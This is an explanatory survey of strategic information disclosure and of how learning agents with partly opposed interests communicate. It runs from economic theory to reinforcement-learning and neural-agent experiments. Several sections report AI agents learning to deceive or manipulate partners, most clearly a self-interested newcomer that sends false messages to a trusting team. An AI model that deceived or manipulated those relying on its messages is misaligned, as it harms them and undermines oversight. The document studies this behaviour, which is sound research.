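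The gap depends partly on the measure, which counts a message as conveying nothing if it leaves a rational receiver just short of even odds. Fréchette and colleagues also compared the rational receiver's average belief that the ball was red when it was red with her average belief when it was blue. The predicted difference under full commitment is 0.25. The observed difference was 0.30 for senders who could lie and 0.69 for those who could only hide information. The evidence is therefore strong that senders reveal too much when they can't lie, but not that they reveal too little when they can.

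### Why silence looks like bad news

The example of the prosecutor with conclusive evidence had only two kinds of defendant, but Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed independently in 1981 that the argument extends to any number of states. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. An employer wants to estimate each student's average. Students can show their transcripts or keep them private, but can't alter them, and each wants the highest possible estimate.

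Suppose that only students with a GPA of at least 3.8 show their transcripts. The rest average 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who withholds a transcript, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, which gives those between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to disclose too. The next average is 2.225, and the process continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. The employer learns every student's GPA, even though the conflict of interest is as strong as the prosecutor's, since every student wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth.

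Unravelling also makes the commitment assumption less demanding than it looks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor doesn't have to commit to reporting every result, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and he can't forge anything. The judge would assume the worst about a missing result, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by hiding it.

The argument fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and proving it costs c. A sender at the threshold T gets the same payoff from proving its quality, T − c, as from staying silent, T/2, which is the average quality of silent senders. So T = 2c, and a cost of 0.1 keeps the lowest fifth silent. Smith points out that disclosure can't raise the receiver's estimate on average, because raising it for some senders lowers it for the rest. Before learning their quality, senders would therefore prefer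 to commit never to disclose and save the cost.

### Hiding among the uninformed

Even when disclosure is free, some information stays hidden if the receiver can't tell whether the sender has any. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. As Smith explains it, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

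Let quality again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the sender hold evidence of it with probability q. The receiver's action is her estimate of quality, and the sender wants that to be high. A sender with evidence shows it if quality is above some threshold t. Silence can then come from two groups. Uninformed senders make up a share 1 − q of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. Senders that are hiding something make up a share qt and have an average quality of t/2. The receiver's estimate after silence is therefore

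[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between silence and proof, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability q of holding evidence | Threshold t | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding evidence |
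|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.309 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The threshold is always below the average quality of 1/2, because the receiver knows that some silent senders are hiding bad news. It falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. Even when 99 per cent of senders have evidence, those with quality in the lowest 9 per cent can still hide it, although nine out of ten silent senders are then hiding evidence. A few uninformed senders therefore let many more hide what they know, and the receiver can't tell from a single silence whether a sender is strategic or uninformed.

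The model is an incomplete account of real managers. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of this kind can't explain how often firms forecast bad news. The model assumes that managers care only about today's share price, but they may also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

### Receivers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires receivers to be sceptical enough about what senders leave out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game with verifiable information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

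In the model, credulous receivers encourage silence. Suppose that every sender has evidence, so in theory all should disclose, but a third of receivers assume that a silent sender is average and estimate its quality at 1/2. The other two-thirds know that only senders with quality below a threshold t stay silent, so they estimate t/2. The average estimate after silence is t/3 + 1/6. A sender at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal t, which gives t = 1/4. A quarter of senders now stay silent. Their true average quality is 1/8, so the credulous receivers overestimate them by 3/8 on average. The sceptical receivers estimate the group's average correctly but can no longer tell which of its members are worst.

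Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. That limits what the result implies for agents that learn by trial and error, because a receiver that discovers the true quality after each silence has the data to correct its estimate. The error may persist if the receiver seldom learns the true quality, or if it learned to interpret silence in a different setting.

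### When reputation can replace commitment

A sender that can neither commit nor prove anything may still tell the truth to protect its future credibility. Suppose the prosecutor faces a new judge in each case, the truth comes out after every verdict, and later judges see the full record. They believe him until his first lie and ignore him afterwards. When a defendant is innocent, lying gets him one conviction now and none later, while honesty gets him none now and an average of 0.3 per case from then on. If he values each case at δ times the one before, honesty is at least as good for him when 0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.77. A prosecutor this patient can therefore average 0.3 convictions per case, as many as he would with provable evidence.

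Patience alone will not get the prosecutor to 0.6. To match the committed investigation, he would have to lie about innocent defendants at random, 3/7 of the time. But he will randomise only if lying and honesty are equally good for him, so the plan can earn him no more than the 0.3 he would get by always telling the truth. To keep him indifferent, later judges would have to punish some of his lies by trusting him less, which would cancel out what he gained from lying.

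Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, proved a general version of this result. A patient sender can match the payoff from commitment only if receivers observe its past accuracy perfectly and its best plan is partitional, meaning that it always sends the same message in a given state. The prosecutor's plan fails the second condition. The later journal version shows, however, that a public record containing only coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without punishments that lower payoffs. Intuitively, if judges see only how often the prosecutor's reports have been false over many cases, they can hold him to an overall rate without reacting to each lie.

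Reputation can achieve more when receivers are unsure of the sender's motives. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed such a sender, who becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy may then act like a friend for a while and exploit the receiver's trust later.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, apply this idea to a repeated game with the same structure as the prosecutor's. Receivers think the sender may be a type that always follows a fixed rule, and the sender's reputation is the probability they assign to this. Suppose the fixed type lies about one innocent defendant in five, the prosecutor's reputation is 0.5, and judges expect a strategic prosecutor to lie about three in five. The overall expected rate of lying is then 0.4, just below 3/7, so judges still convict. By Bayes' rule, an exposed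 lie lowers his reputation to 0.25, while an honest report of innocence raises it to 0.67. Above a reputation of 5/7, judges would convict even if they expected a strategic prosecutor to lie every time. Mathevet and colleagues find that a sender with a very high reputation lies every time, and the receiver keeps trusting it.

A sufficiently patient sender is nearly certain to earn at least what the fixed type would, which is 0.44 per case in this example. That figure approaches the 0.6 available with commitment as the fixed type's rate of lying approaches 3/7. But Mathevet and colleagues show that, for any given level of patience, imitating a type too close to this ideal usually backfires. If the fixed type lied 42 per cent of the time and the prosecutor's reputation were 0.5, judges would convict only if they expected a strategic prosecutor to lie at most 44 per cent of the time. The two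 types would then behave almost identically, so honesty would hardly improve the prosecutor's reputation and he would have little reason to forgo a conviction. Mathevet and colleagues also cite an earlier proof by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that the sender eventually loses even a successful reputation, though a patient sender loses it too late to reduce the average payoff much.

Reputation also depends on receivers finding out the truth. If judges saw only the prosecutor's reports, he could call 60 per cent of defendants guilty at random and produce the same record as the committed investigation. They could tell the difference only by learning later which defendants were innocent.

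## Do reinforcement learners reach the silence that theory predicts?

Crawford and Sobel's equilibria describe players who know the game and can work out each other's best replies. A program that starts with meaningless symbols and learns only from its rewards might settle on any of these equilibria, or on none. Two teams have tested such programs in the Crawford–Sobel game. In one study, the learners revealed roughly as much as the better equilibria allow, and revealed nothing when the bias was large. In the other, a biased sender never settled on a fixed language and revealed more than any equilibrium allows.

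### When both players learn

Condorelli and Furlan let the sender and the receiver learn together. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. The sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions, 0.1 apart. Each player keeps a table of estimates. The sender's table holds the reward it expects from each message in each state, and the receiver's holds the reward it expects from each action after each message. After every round, each player corrects the one entry it has just used:

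Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)].

Here s is what the player observed, a is what it did, r is the reward and α is the learning rate, set at 0.1. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the sender's estimated reward for sending a certain message at state 0.4 is −0.05. It sends the message, and the receiver chooses 0.6. The best choice for the sender was 0.52, so its reward is −0.0064. The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards that reward, to about −0.0456.

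The players choose by a softmax rule, which is Boltzmann rationality with an adjustable temperature τ. The probability of choosing a after observing s is

e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options a′. The temperature τ controls how much the players explore. It starts at 0.1, when a message with an estimate of −0.01 is only 1.5 times as likely as one with an estimate of −0.05. After about 460,000 rounds it has fallen to 0.01, and the better message is 55 times as likely. The temperature keeps falling towards zero, so exploration dies out. The players don't condition their choices on earlier rounds, so they can't build reputations or punish lies.

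With only six states, the most informative equilibrium changes in steps as the bias grows:

| Bias b | States that share a message | Normalised mutual information | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| above 0.30 | all | 0 | 0.117 |

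The limits follow from the sender's choice at the top of each pool. In the fourth row, for example, a sender at state 0 gets an action of 0 if it reveals the state and 0.6 if it joins the others. It wants an action of b, so it reveals the state when b is below 0.3. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

Condorelli and Furlan ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Most runs ended in an equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around the biases where full honesty stops being an equilibrium and where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply.

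The messages became less informative as the bias grew. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium in the table or the one in the next row down, and once the bias was clearly above 0.3, they babbled. Condorelli and Furlan found that the learners reached the lower equilibrium when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. At a bias of 0.29, for instance, a sender at state 0 loses 0.084 by revealing the state and 0.096 by sending the message used for all the other states. Such a small difference may be hard to learn while the partner is still exploring.

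At small biases the learners revealed less than they could have. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but they played it only when the bias was close to zero. By 0.05 they had moved to the three-message equilibrium in the table's second row, which conveys 56 per cent of the information. The students in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed more than theory predicts, and Condorelli and Furlan conclude that simple reinforcement learning fits human behaviour poorly in this game. But the students played only 31 rounds, while the programs played hundreds of thousands, so the comparison doesn't show what people would do with as much practice.

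The main results held with three or nine states, with extra messages and with other loss functions. Nine states made learning noisier, because the players visited each table entry less often. When the sender had only three messages, the players tended to find the most informative equilibrium possible with three messages. Slower cooling, which means more exploration, brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

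In one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions, but they admit they have no convincing explanation. Such ties alone can't explain the receiver's loss, because a receiver that picks any of its best replies does at least as well as one that ignores the messages. Some of these receivers had presumably not learned their best replies.

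### When the receiver always knows the code

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, let only the sender learn. Their receiver knows how likely the sender currently is to send each message in each state, and always responds with the average state that the message implies. They have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts. One algorithm advises so many hosts that they can learn its behavior faster than it changes, and no single host can expect to influence what it learns.

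The game has 21 states, 0.05 apart, and 21 messages. The sender uses a table and a softmax rule like those above, but with a small probability ε it picks a message entirely at random. In the simulations, ε was 0.001 and the temperature stopped falling at 0.0001, so exploration never ended.

When the sender has no bias, babbling is unstable. Suppose the sender uses all 21 messages equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender then becomes twice as likely to use one message at state 0.1. The average state behind that message falls to 0.482, and so does the receiver's action. At state 0.1, the sender's loss from the message falls from 0.160 to 0.146, so the sender learns to use it more. At state 0.9, the loss rises to 0.175, so the sender learns to avoid the message there. Both changes lower the receiver's action further, which reinforces them.

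Eccles and colleagues described agents for which a slight correlation between state and message had no effect, because the receiver's best guess stayed the same. Here the receiver can adjust its action by any amount and responds to every change in the sender's behaviour, so even a tiny correlation affects the sender's reward.

Calvano and colleagues prove that, when exploration is rare enough, any language the unbiased sender settles on must have three features. First, the states pooled under one message are consecutive. Second, the middle state, 0.5, does not share its messages with any other state, because the receiver already chooses 0.5 after a message that the sender uses only by accident. Third, neighbouring pools differ in size by at most one state, since otherwise a sender at the edge of the larger pool would gain by sending the smaller pool's message.

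These conditions limit how bad the outcome can be. With 21 states, the worst language that satisfies them reveals 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 exactly and groups the remaining states on each side into pools of two, three and four, moving outwards. The receiver still gets 98 per cent of what it would gain from full honesty instead of babbling. In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the receiver's lowest share of that gain was 98.0 per cent and the median was 98.6.

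The sender withholds more than these percentages suggest. Normalised mutual information is only about 0.68 in the worst language, because it counts mistaking a state of 0 for 0.15 as lost information, even though the mistake barely lowers the receiver's payoff. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose a measure based on payoffs, since some information doesn't affect the receiver's action. A designer who cares about a different decision, or about oversight of the sender, might care about the missing third of the information.

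### How exploration makes exaggeration pay

When the players' interests coincide, full honesty would be ideal for both, but no run in the main simulations ended with it. The sender's own exploration disrupts honesty, so even the runs that began with full honesty ended with some states pooled. Those runs reached a median of 99.5 per cent of the possible benefit.

Suppose the sender reports the true state 80 per cent of the time and picks a message at random otherwise. The receiver can't tell an honest report from a random one, so it moves its action towards the middle. After hearing "0.10", it chooses 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.18. At state 0.10, an honest report produces an action that is too high for both players. If the sender says "0" instead, the receiver chooses 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.10. This false report earns a higher reward, so the sender learns to repeat it.

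Senders at other states away from the middle have a similar reason to make the state sound more extreme than it is. At the ends of the range, they run out of more extreme messages, so they end up using one message for several of the lowest states and another for several of the highest. The exaggeration also helps the receiver, at least at first, because it corrects for the receiver's caution. But once several states share a message, the receiver can no longer tell them apart.

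With 21 states, a sender at 0.05 gains from saying "0" once more than about 5 per cent of its messages are random. The permanent rate in the simulations was only 0.1 per cent, far too low to have this effect. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the pools form early, while the temperature is high and the sender is choosing almost at random. The pools are still in equilibrium after exploration falls, so the sender can stay stuck with them. When the team lowered the temperature very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always escaped and learned full honesty.

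### A language that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias b is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 in their game), the sender has zero probability of settling on any equilibrium. Their proof concerns what happens to messages that an equilibrium doesn't need.

When the bias is 0.2, the sender in the best equilibrium of the 21-state game reveals only whether the state is above 0.10. The receiver answers with 0.575 if it is and 0.05 if it is not. This takes two messages, which leaves 19 spare. If the sender uses the spare messages only when exploring, they are equally likely in every state, so the receiver answers them with 0.5. At state 0.30 the sender wants exactly 0.5, but its usual message gets it 0.575. It gains by switching to a spare message, and the equilibrium breaks down.

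The sender might instead use the extra messages as synonyms, as babbling senders do in the standard theory. But this arrangement is unstable too. Suppose two messages both mean "above 0.10" and the sender happens to use one slightly more often in the higher states. The receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher action, which makes the message more attractive to the sender in high states and less so in low ones. The difference in meaning grows until the messages are no longer synonyms.

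In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender instead kept one or more stable pools at the top of the range, while its messages for lower states changed in a continual cycle. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and each of the lower states briefly has its own message. At state 0 the sender wants an action of 0.10, so it starts to use the message for state 0.10. The receiver now gets that message from two states, so it lowers its action to 0.05. At state 0.10 the sender wants 0.20, so it switches to a message for a higher state. That makes the message less useful at the states where the sender already used it, so at those states it moves up as well.

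Meanwhile, the sender has stopped using its original message for state 0. The message still appears occasionally because of exploration, and the receiver learns to respond to it with 0.5. The sender wants exactly that response at state 0.40, so it starts using the message there, which distinguishes 0.40 from the lower states where it had been sending the same message as at 0.40. The receiver soon learns that the message now means 0.40. The sender then begins to use it at lower states too, another message goes unused at the lowest states, and the process starts again. Calvano and colleagues compare this pattern to an escalator.

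At any moment, the lower part of this language reveals the state almost fully. On average, both players did better than in the best equilibrium of the ordinary cheap-talk game. They gain together because the sender's expected loss still equals the receiver's plus b². The sender adjusts its message in each state without accounting for how this affects the message's meaning in other states, so it hasn't learned to persuade in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense.

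A biased sender can't exploit this receiver for long, because the receiver always knows which states currently lead the sender to use each message. Each exaggeration changes what the message means, so the sender has to exaggerate in a new way. The high level of communication therefore depends on the receiver continuing to learn. A receiver that stopped learning a few thousand rounds ago could be badly misled.

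The cycle can also mislead researchers who measure the language, because over a long log the same message may have meant 0, then 0.40, then something lower. A researcher who pooled all the rounds could find little relation between states and messages and conclude that the sender was withholding information, even though the receiver could interpret nearly every message when it arrived. Measuring the information in short windows would avoid this mistake.

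Calvano and colleagues also gave the messages a natural meaning, so that "0.40" suggests a state of 0.40. They either imposed a small penalty for departing from that meaning or included some receivers that took every message literally. The same broad patterns appeared, and the sender tended to use the messages with their natural meanings.

Slow cooling, which prolongs exploration, led the unbiased sender to full honesty but lowered the biased sender's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether the sender's interests match the receiver's therefore can't tell whether long exploration will help or hurt.

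### Why the two studies disagree

Learners often fail to settle into stable play against each other. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces this finding to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that players who repeatedly choose the best response to their opponent's past play can cycle instead of converging to an equilibrium. Later researchers found similar cycles with several other learning rules. The stable play that Condorelli and Furlan observed therefore also needs explaining.

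The studies differ most obviously in the receiver. Calvano and colleagues addressed this difference only in part, by proving that their results still hold if the receiver has to learn the code instead of knowing it instantly, provided that its learning becomes much faster than the sender's. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, both players had the same learning rate, and the receiver had 66 table entries to learn while the sender had 36. Neither team studied receivers that learned only somewhat faster than the sender, so nobody knows at what point stable play gives way to cycles.

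Learning can converge rather than cycle even when the receiver always gives its best response. Sémirat and Forges (2023), in *Forward-neologism-proof equilibrium and better response dynamics*, studied a process that typically starts from full honesty. States gradually join pools as long as the sender in one state would prefer an action that the receiver takes for another. Their *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games* develops the idea with a receiver that responds optimally after every change, and every run converges. Gordon and colleagues also proved convergence, but only for players who follow a shared ranking of messages.

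Lasting exploration is a more likely cause. In the process that Sémirat and Forges describe, the sender is drawn to actions that the receiver already takes for other states, so abandoned messages seem to play no part. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, exploration keeps abandoned messages in use just often enough for the receiver to answer them with 0.5, which gives the sender a reason to deviate from every equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's players eventually stop exploring, so once the sender abandons a message, the receiver gets no new experience of it and its estimates stop changing. Condorelli and Furlan report that receivers learned to answer surplus messages in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them.

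This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is still an inference. A direct test would give Condorelli and Furlan's players a permanent minimum rate of exploration, or let exploration die out completely in the other model, and neither team did either. Their results on cooling don't settle the matter, because they varied how quickly exploration fell and not whether it eventually stopped.

The number of states probably explains less of the disagreement about biased senders. Condorelli and Furlan found similar behaviour with three, six and nine states. The instability theorem also applies to games with few states, and with six it covers every bias above 0.1, including the whole range in which Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled on partial honesty.

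The number of states may matter more when there is no bias. Condorelli and Furlan's players learned full honesty at biases close to zero, while those in the main simulations by Calvano and colleagues never did. With six widely spaced states, a false report moves the action much further. By the same calculation as before, a sender at state 0.2 would gain from saying "0" only if more than 25 per cent of its messages were random, compared with 5 per cent in the 21-state game. Early exploration is therefore less likely to lead a sender with six states to exaggerate.

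The two studies barely overlap on the question of complete silence. In the 21-state game, babbling becomes the only equilibrium at a bias of about 0.26, and Calvano and colleagues simulated biases only up to 0.2. Their theorem implies that a sender with a larger bias wouldn't settle on babbling either, but it doesn't show how much the changing messages would convey. The only direct evidence on strong conflicts of interest comes from Condorelli and Furlan, whose learners did fall silent.

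Calvano and colleagues conjecture that there will be less communication if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender. The sender would be adapting to outdated responses and might overcorrect. Its messages could become more and more extreme, and the cycles could grow or collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's players learned at the same rate and still communicated at moderate biases, so a receiver doesn't have to learn faster than the sender for some information to get through. However, those players also stopped exploring, and their results provide little evidence about a receiver that learns much more slowly than the sender.

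Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could train a sender whose algorithm gives weight to future rewards. The receiver would penalise messages it dislikes until the sender adopted the policy the receiver preferred. Their main model excludes this possibility because each receiver cares only about the current round.

Both studies rely on tables, which treat every state as unrelated to its neighbours. A sender that discovers what to say at 0.40 learns nothing about 0.45 until it encounters that state. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about how far their findings apply, but they defend the method as a standard benchmark that makes the effects of reward easy to trace, and as a building block of more advanced algorithms. A neural network that learned something at 0.40 would usually change its behaviour at 0.45 as well. That could help it find a useful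 code with far less experience, but if exaggerating raised its reward in one state, it could also start exaggerating in many others at once.

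## When do neural agents with partly opposed interests stop talking?

Neural networks can handle tasks that are too large for tables, such as bargaining over several goods or moving around a map. Early experiments suggested that they would learn to talk only if they shared a reward. Later work found that networks with partly conflicting rewards could also learn to communicate. It also found that some agents stayed silent to protect an advantage, while others did so because no partner had ever responded to their messages.

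### The unused language channel

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has private values for the items, from 0 to 10 points per unit. The agents take turns proposing a division or accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit an agent could learn to wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

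The agents could communicate through a proposal channel, a language channel, or both. The proposal channel shows each agent the division that the other proposes, which is binding once accepted. The language channel carries strings of arbitrary symbols, so it is cheap talk. When the proposal channel is closed, proposals still determine the division, but each agent has to accept or reject the other's proposal without seeing it.

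Some agents were self-interested, earning only the value of their own items. Pairs of these agents achieved 77 per cent of the highest possible joint total with neither language nor visible proposals, 75 per cent with language alone and 87 per cent with both, so only the proposals helped. In one game with visible proposals, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. The last proposal gave B four peppers and a cherry and left the rest to A. A scored 37 points and B scored 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

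Other pairs were rewarded with the joint total. They achieved 95 per cent with neither channel and 99 per cent with language alone. To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the private values from the messages. It predicted B's values correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the messages. It predicted A's values correctly only 26 per cent of the time. B was evidently reporting its values, and A was using them to work out the division. For self-interested pairs, the figures were 25 and 21 per cent, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol.

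Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theory, which allows coarse messages when interests diverge moderately. They also suspected that the agents' lack of memory mattered, because an agent that can't remember earlier games can't punish a lie.

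### Varying the conflict by degrees

The bargaining game offers no simple way to adjust how far the agents' interests conflict. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, therefore designed a game on a circle. The sender sees its target, a random point on the circle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, and the receiver sees neither. It gets one symbol from the sender and picks a point. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

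Suppose b is 30 and the sender's target is at 100 degrees, which puts the receiver's at 130. At any point between the targets, the players' losses add up to 30 degrees. At 115, for example, each loses 15. At a random point, each loses 90 on average, for a total of 180, so good communication could reduce their total loss by 150. The possible reduction is always 180 − b. When b is 180, communication can't reduce the total loss, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

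The team tested biases from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. The lowest total loss rose in proportion to the bias. When the bias was moderate, both agents did better than they would have without communication. At 120 degrees the messages conveyed almost nothing, although communication could still have reduced the agents' total loss by 60 degrees. For each bias, the team tried 100 training configurations and reported the best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce communication between competitors, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

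The result matches Crawford and Sobel's theory less closely than Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest. On Crawford and Sobel's line, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The same calculation on the circle requires each interval to be 4b shorter than the one before. Since the last interval borders the first, the lengths would have to shrink all the way round and still return to the starting length, which is impossible. So with any bias b above zero, the game has only uninformative equilibria if the receiver picks one point for each symbol.

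The agents communicated anyway, and their policies generally never settled. The tabular sender that Calvano and colleagues studied also stayed informative by constantly changing its code. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium won't last through training, whatever the architecture. That may well be true of any fixed protocol, but the agents on the circle kept communicating as their protocols changed.

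### Information the sender would do better to hide

When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender transmit a real number instead of a symbol, total losses fell further. But the team's breakdown by player showed that the lower total didn't mean better communication. In the best runs at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender lost nearly the full bias. The sender would have lost only 90 degrees by sending random numbers.

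The team calls this manipulation and reserves "communication" for exchanges that benefit both agents. The sender's number worked as a cue, giving away information the sender would have done better to keep. Lack of skill can therefore keep an agent from withholding information as well as from sharing it. The receiver may have had the easier task, since it could calculate from each error how to correct its action, while the sender had to learn by trial and error.

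The total loss doesn't show how evenly the agents share it. At a bias of 120, losses of 60 each and losses of 0 and 120 have the same sum, but their squares add up to 7,200 and 14,400. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum of squared losses to choose between training configurations, then checking that both agents gain. They also found another way to train agents with real-valued messages that avoided exploitation, and a few runs with discrete symbols were exploitative too.

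### Why one negotiator kept quiet

Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the bargaining experiment. With neither channel open, agent A, which moves first, took nearly everything. B couldn't see what it was accepting, but it risked getting nothing if it held out. Opening the language channel changed almost nothing. In the original experiment, agents with only this channel open had split the items more evenly, though erratically. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce that result, even with help from the original researchers.

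To test whether the agents were silent because inventing a language was too hard, the team replaced the symbols with a much simpler choice of whether to show or hide the number of each item in a proposal. B tended to show its numbers, but A learned to hide all of its numbers. When proposals were always visible, the two agents split the items almost evenly, so A had a lot to lose by revealing them. This is strong evidence that incentives kept A silent in the repeated experiment, but weaker evidence about the original agents, since neither of them dominated when they had only language.

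If that explanation is right, removing A's advantage should lead the agents to communicate. The team changed the rules so that a game ended only when one agent repeated the other's latest proposal. B could no longer accept blindly, and without communication both agents did badly. With the language channel open, both earned more, although learning was unstable and they left much of the value unclaimed. Communication required that both sides could gain, but it didn't require a shared reward or the threat of punishment, since these agents were still self-interested and had no memory of earlier games.

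### Messages to a trusting team

An agent can do better than stay silent if its partners keep believing its messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, began by training teams of neural agents to cooperate by sending lists of numbers to their neighbours. In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for visiting squares that no agent had visited before, though in one of the tasks only squares on the right side of the map counted. In a third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

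The researchers then replaced one member with a newcomer that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. Finally, they let the team train again. The table gives the average reward per team member, followed by the newcomer's reward.

| Task | Original team | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
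| Covering the map | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Covering one side | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

When the newcomer sent messages, the average team member's reward fell by 32, 34 and 69 per cent in the three tasks. Retraining recovered 71, 88 and 90 per cent of those losses and left the newcomer with less reward than if it had never been able to send messages.

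To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to take a team member's message and reconstruct what that member could see. The team's messages produced accurate pictures of their surroundings, while the newcomer's produced false ones. When the agents worked in separate areas and didn't compete for squares, the newcomer's messages made no difference to performance. The newcomer got no reward for harming the team, so the deception came from competition over the squares.

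The newcomer had an unusual advantage because its training procedure could use its teammates' networks to calculate how each change to a message would alter their actions. Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided a similar method in their game because they considered it unfair to the receiver. An outsider without access to the team's networks would have to learn by trial and error and might do less damage. The experiment also let only one side adapt at a time, so it doesn't show how the two sides would end up behaving if both kept learning.

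A team already in use may not have time to retrain. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for such teams, in which agents judge their neighbours by the actions they have observed.

### When listening collapses

A receiver can also protect itself by ignoring every message, but this makes communication hard to restart. As in any babbling outcome, the sender then has no reason to be informative and the receiver has no reason to start listening again. Agents that stopped communicating because of a conflict of interest might therefore not resume after the conflict ends.

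The sender in the study by Calvano and colleagues escaped babbling, but its receiver always knew the current code and reacted to the slightest change in it. Two neural networks that learn together don't have this help. Eccles and colleagues measured the problem in a task with fully shared rewards. The sender and the receiver each see their own handwritten digit. The sender transmits one of 20 symbols, and both earn 1 if the receiver names the sum of the digits. A receiver that ignores the symbols is right a tenth of the time.

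At intervals during training, the team calculated how much the best possible receiver could gain from the sender's current messages, and how much the best possible sender could gain from the current receiver. Both gains stayed low throughout ordinary training, so neither agent had much to learn from the other. The team then added a training term that encouraged the sender to use a variety of symbols overall but choose them less randomly in any given situation. A separate term encouraged the receiver to act differently when it saw messages than when they were blanked out.

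In a second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it. Its partner can reach the treasure but has to search for it. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agents clearly did better than they could have without communicating.

| Added training terms | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For the receiver | 88% | 64% |
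| For the sender | 98% | 84% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

When only the receiver had an added term, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed; the order reversed when only the sender had one. Either agent could therefore break the deadlock by giving the other something to learn from.

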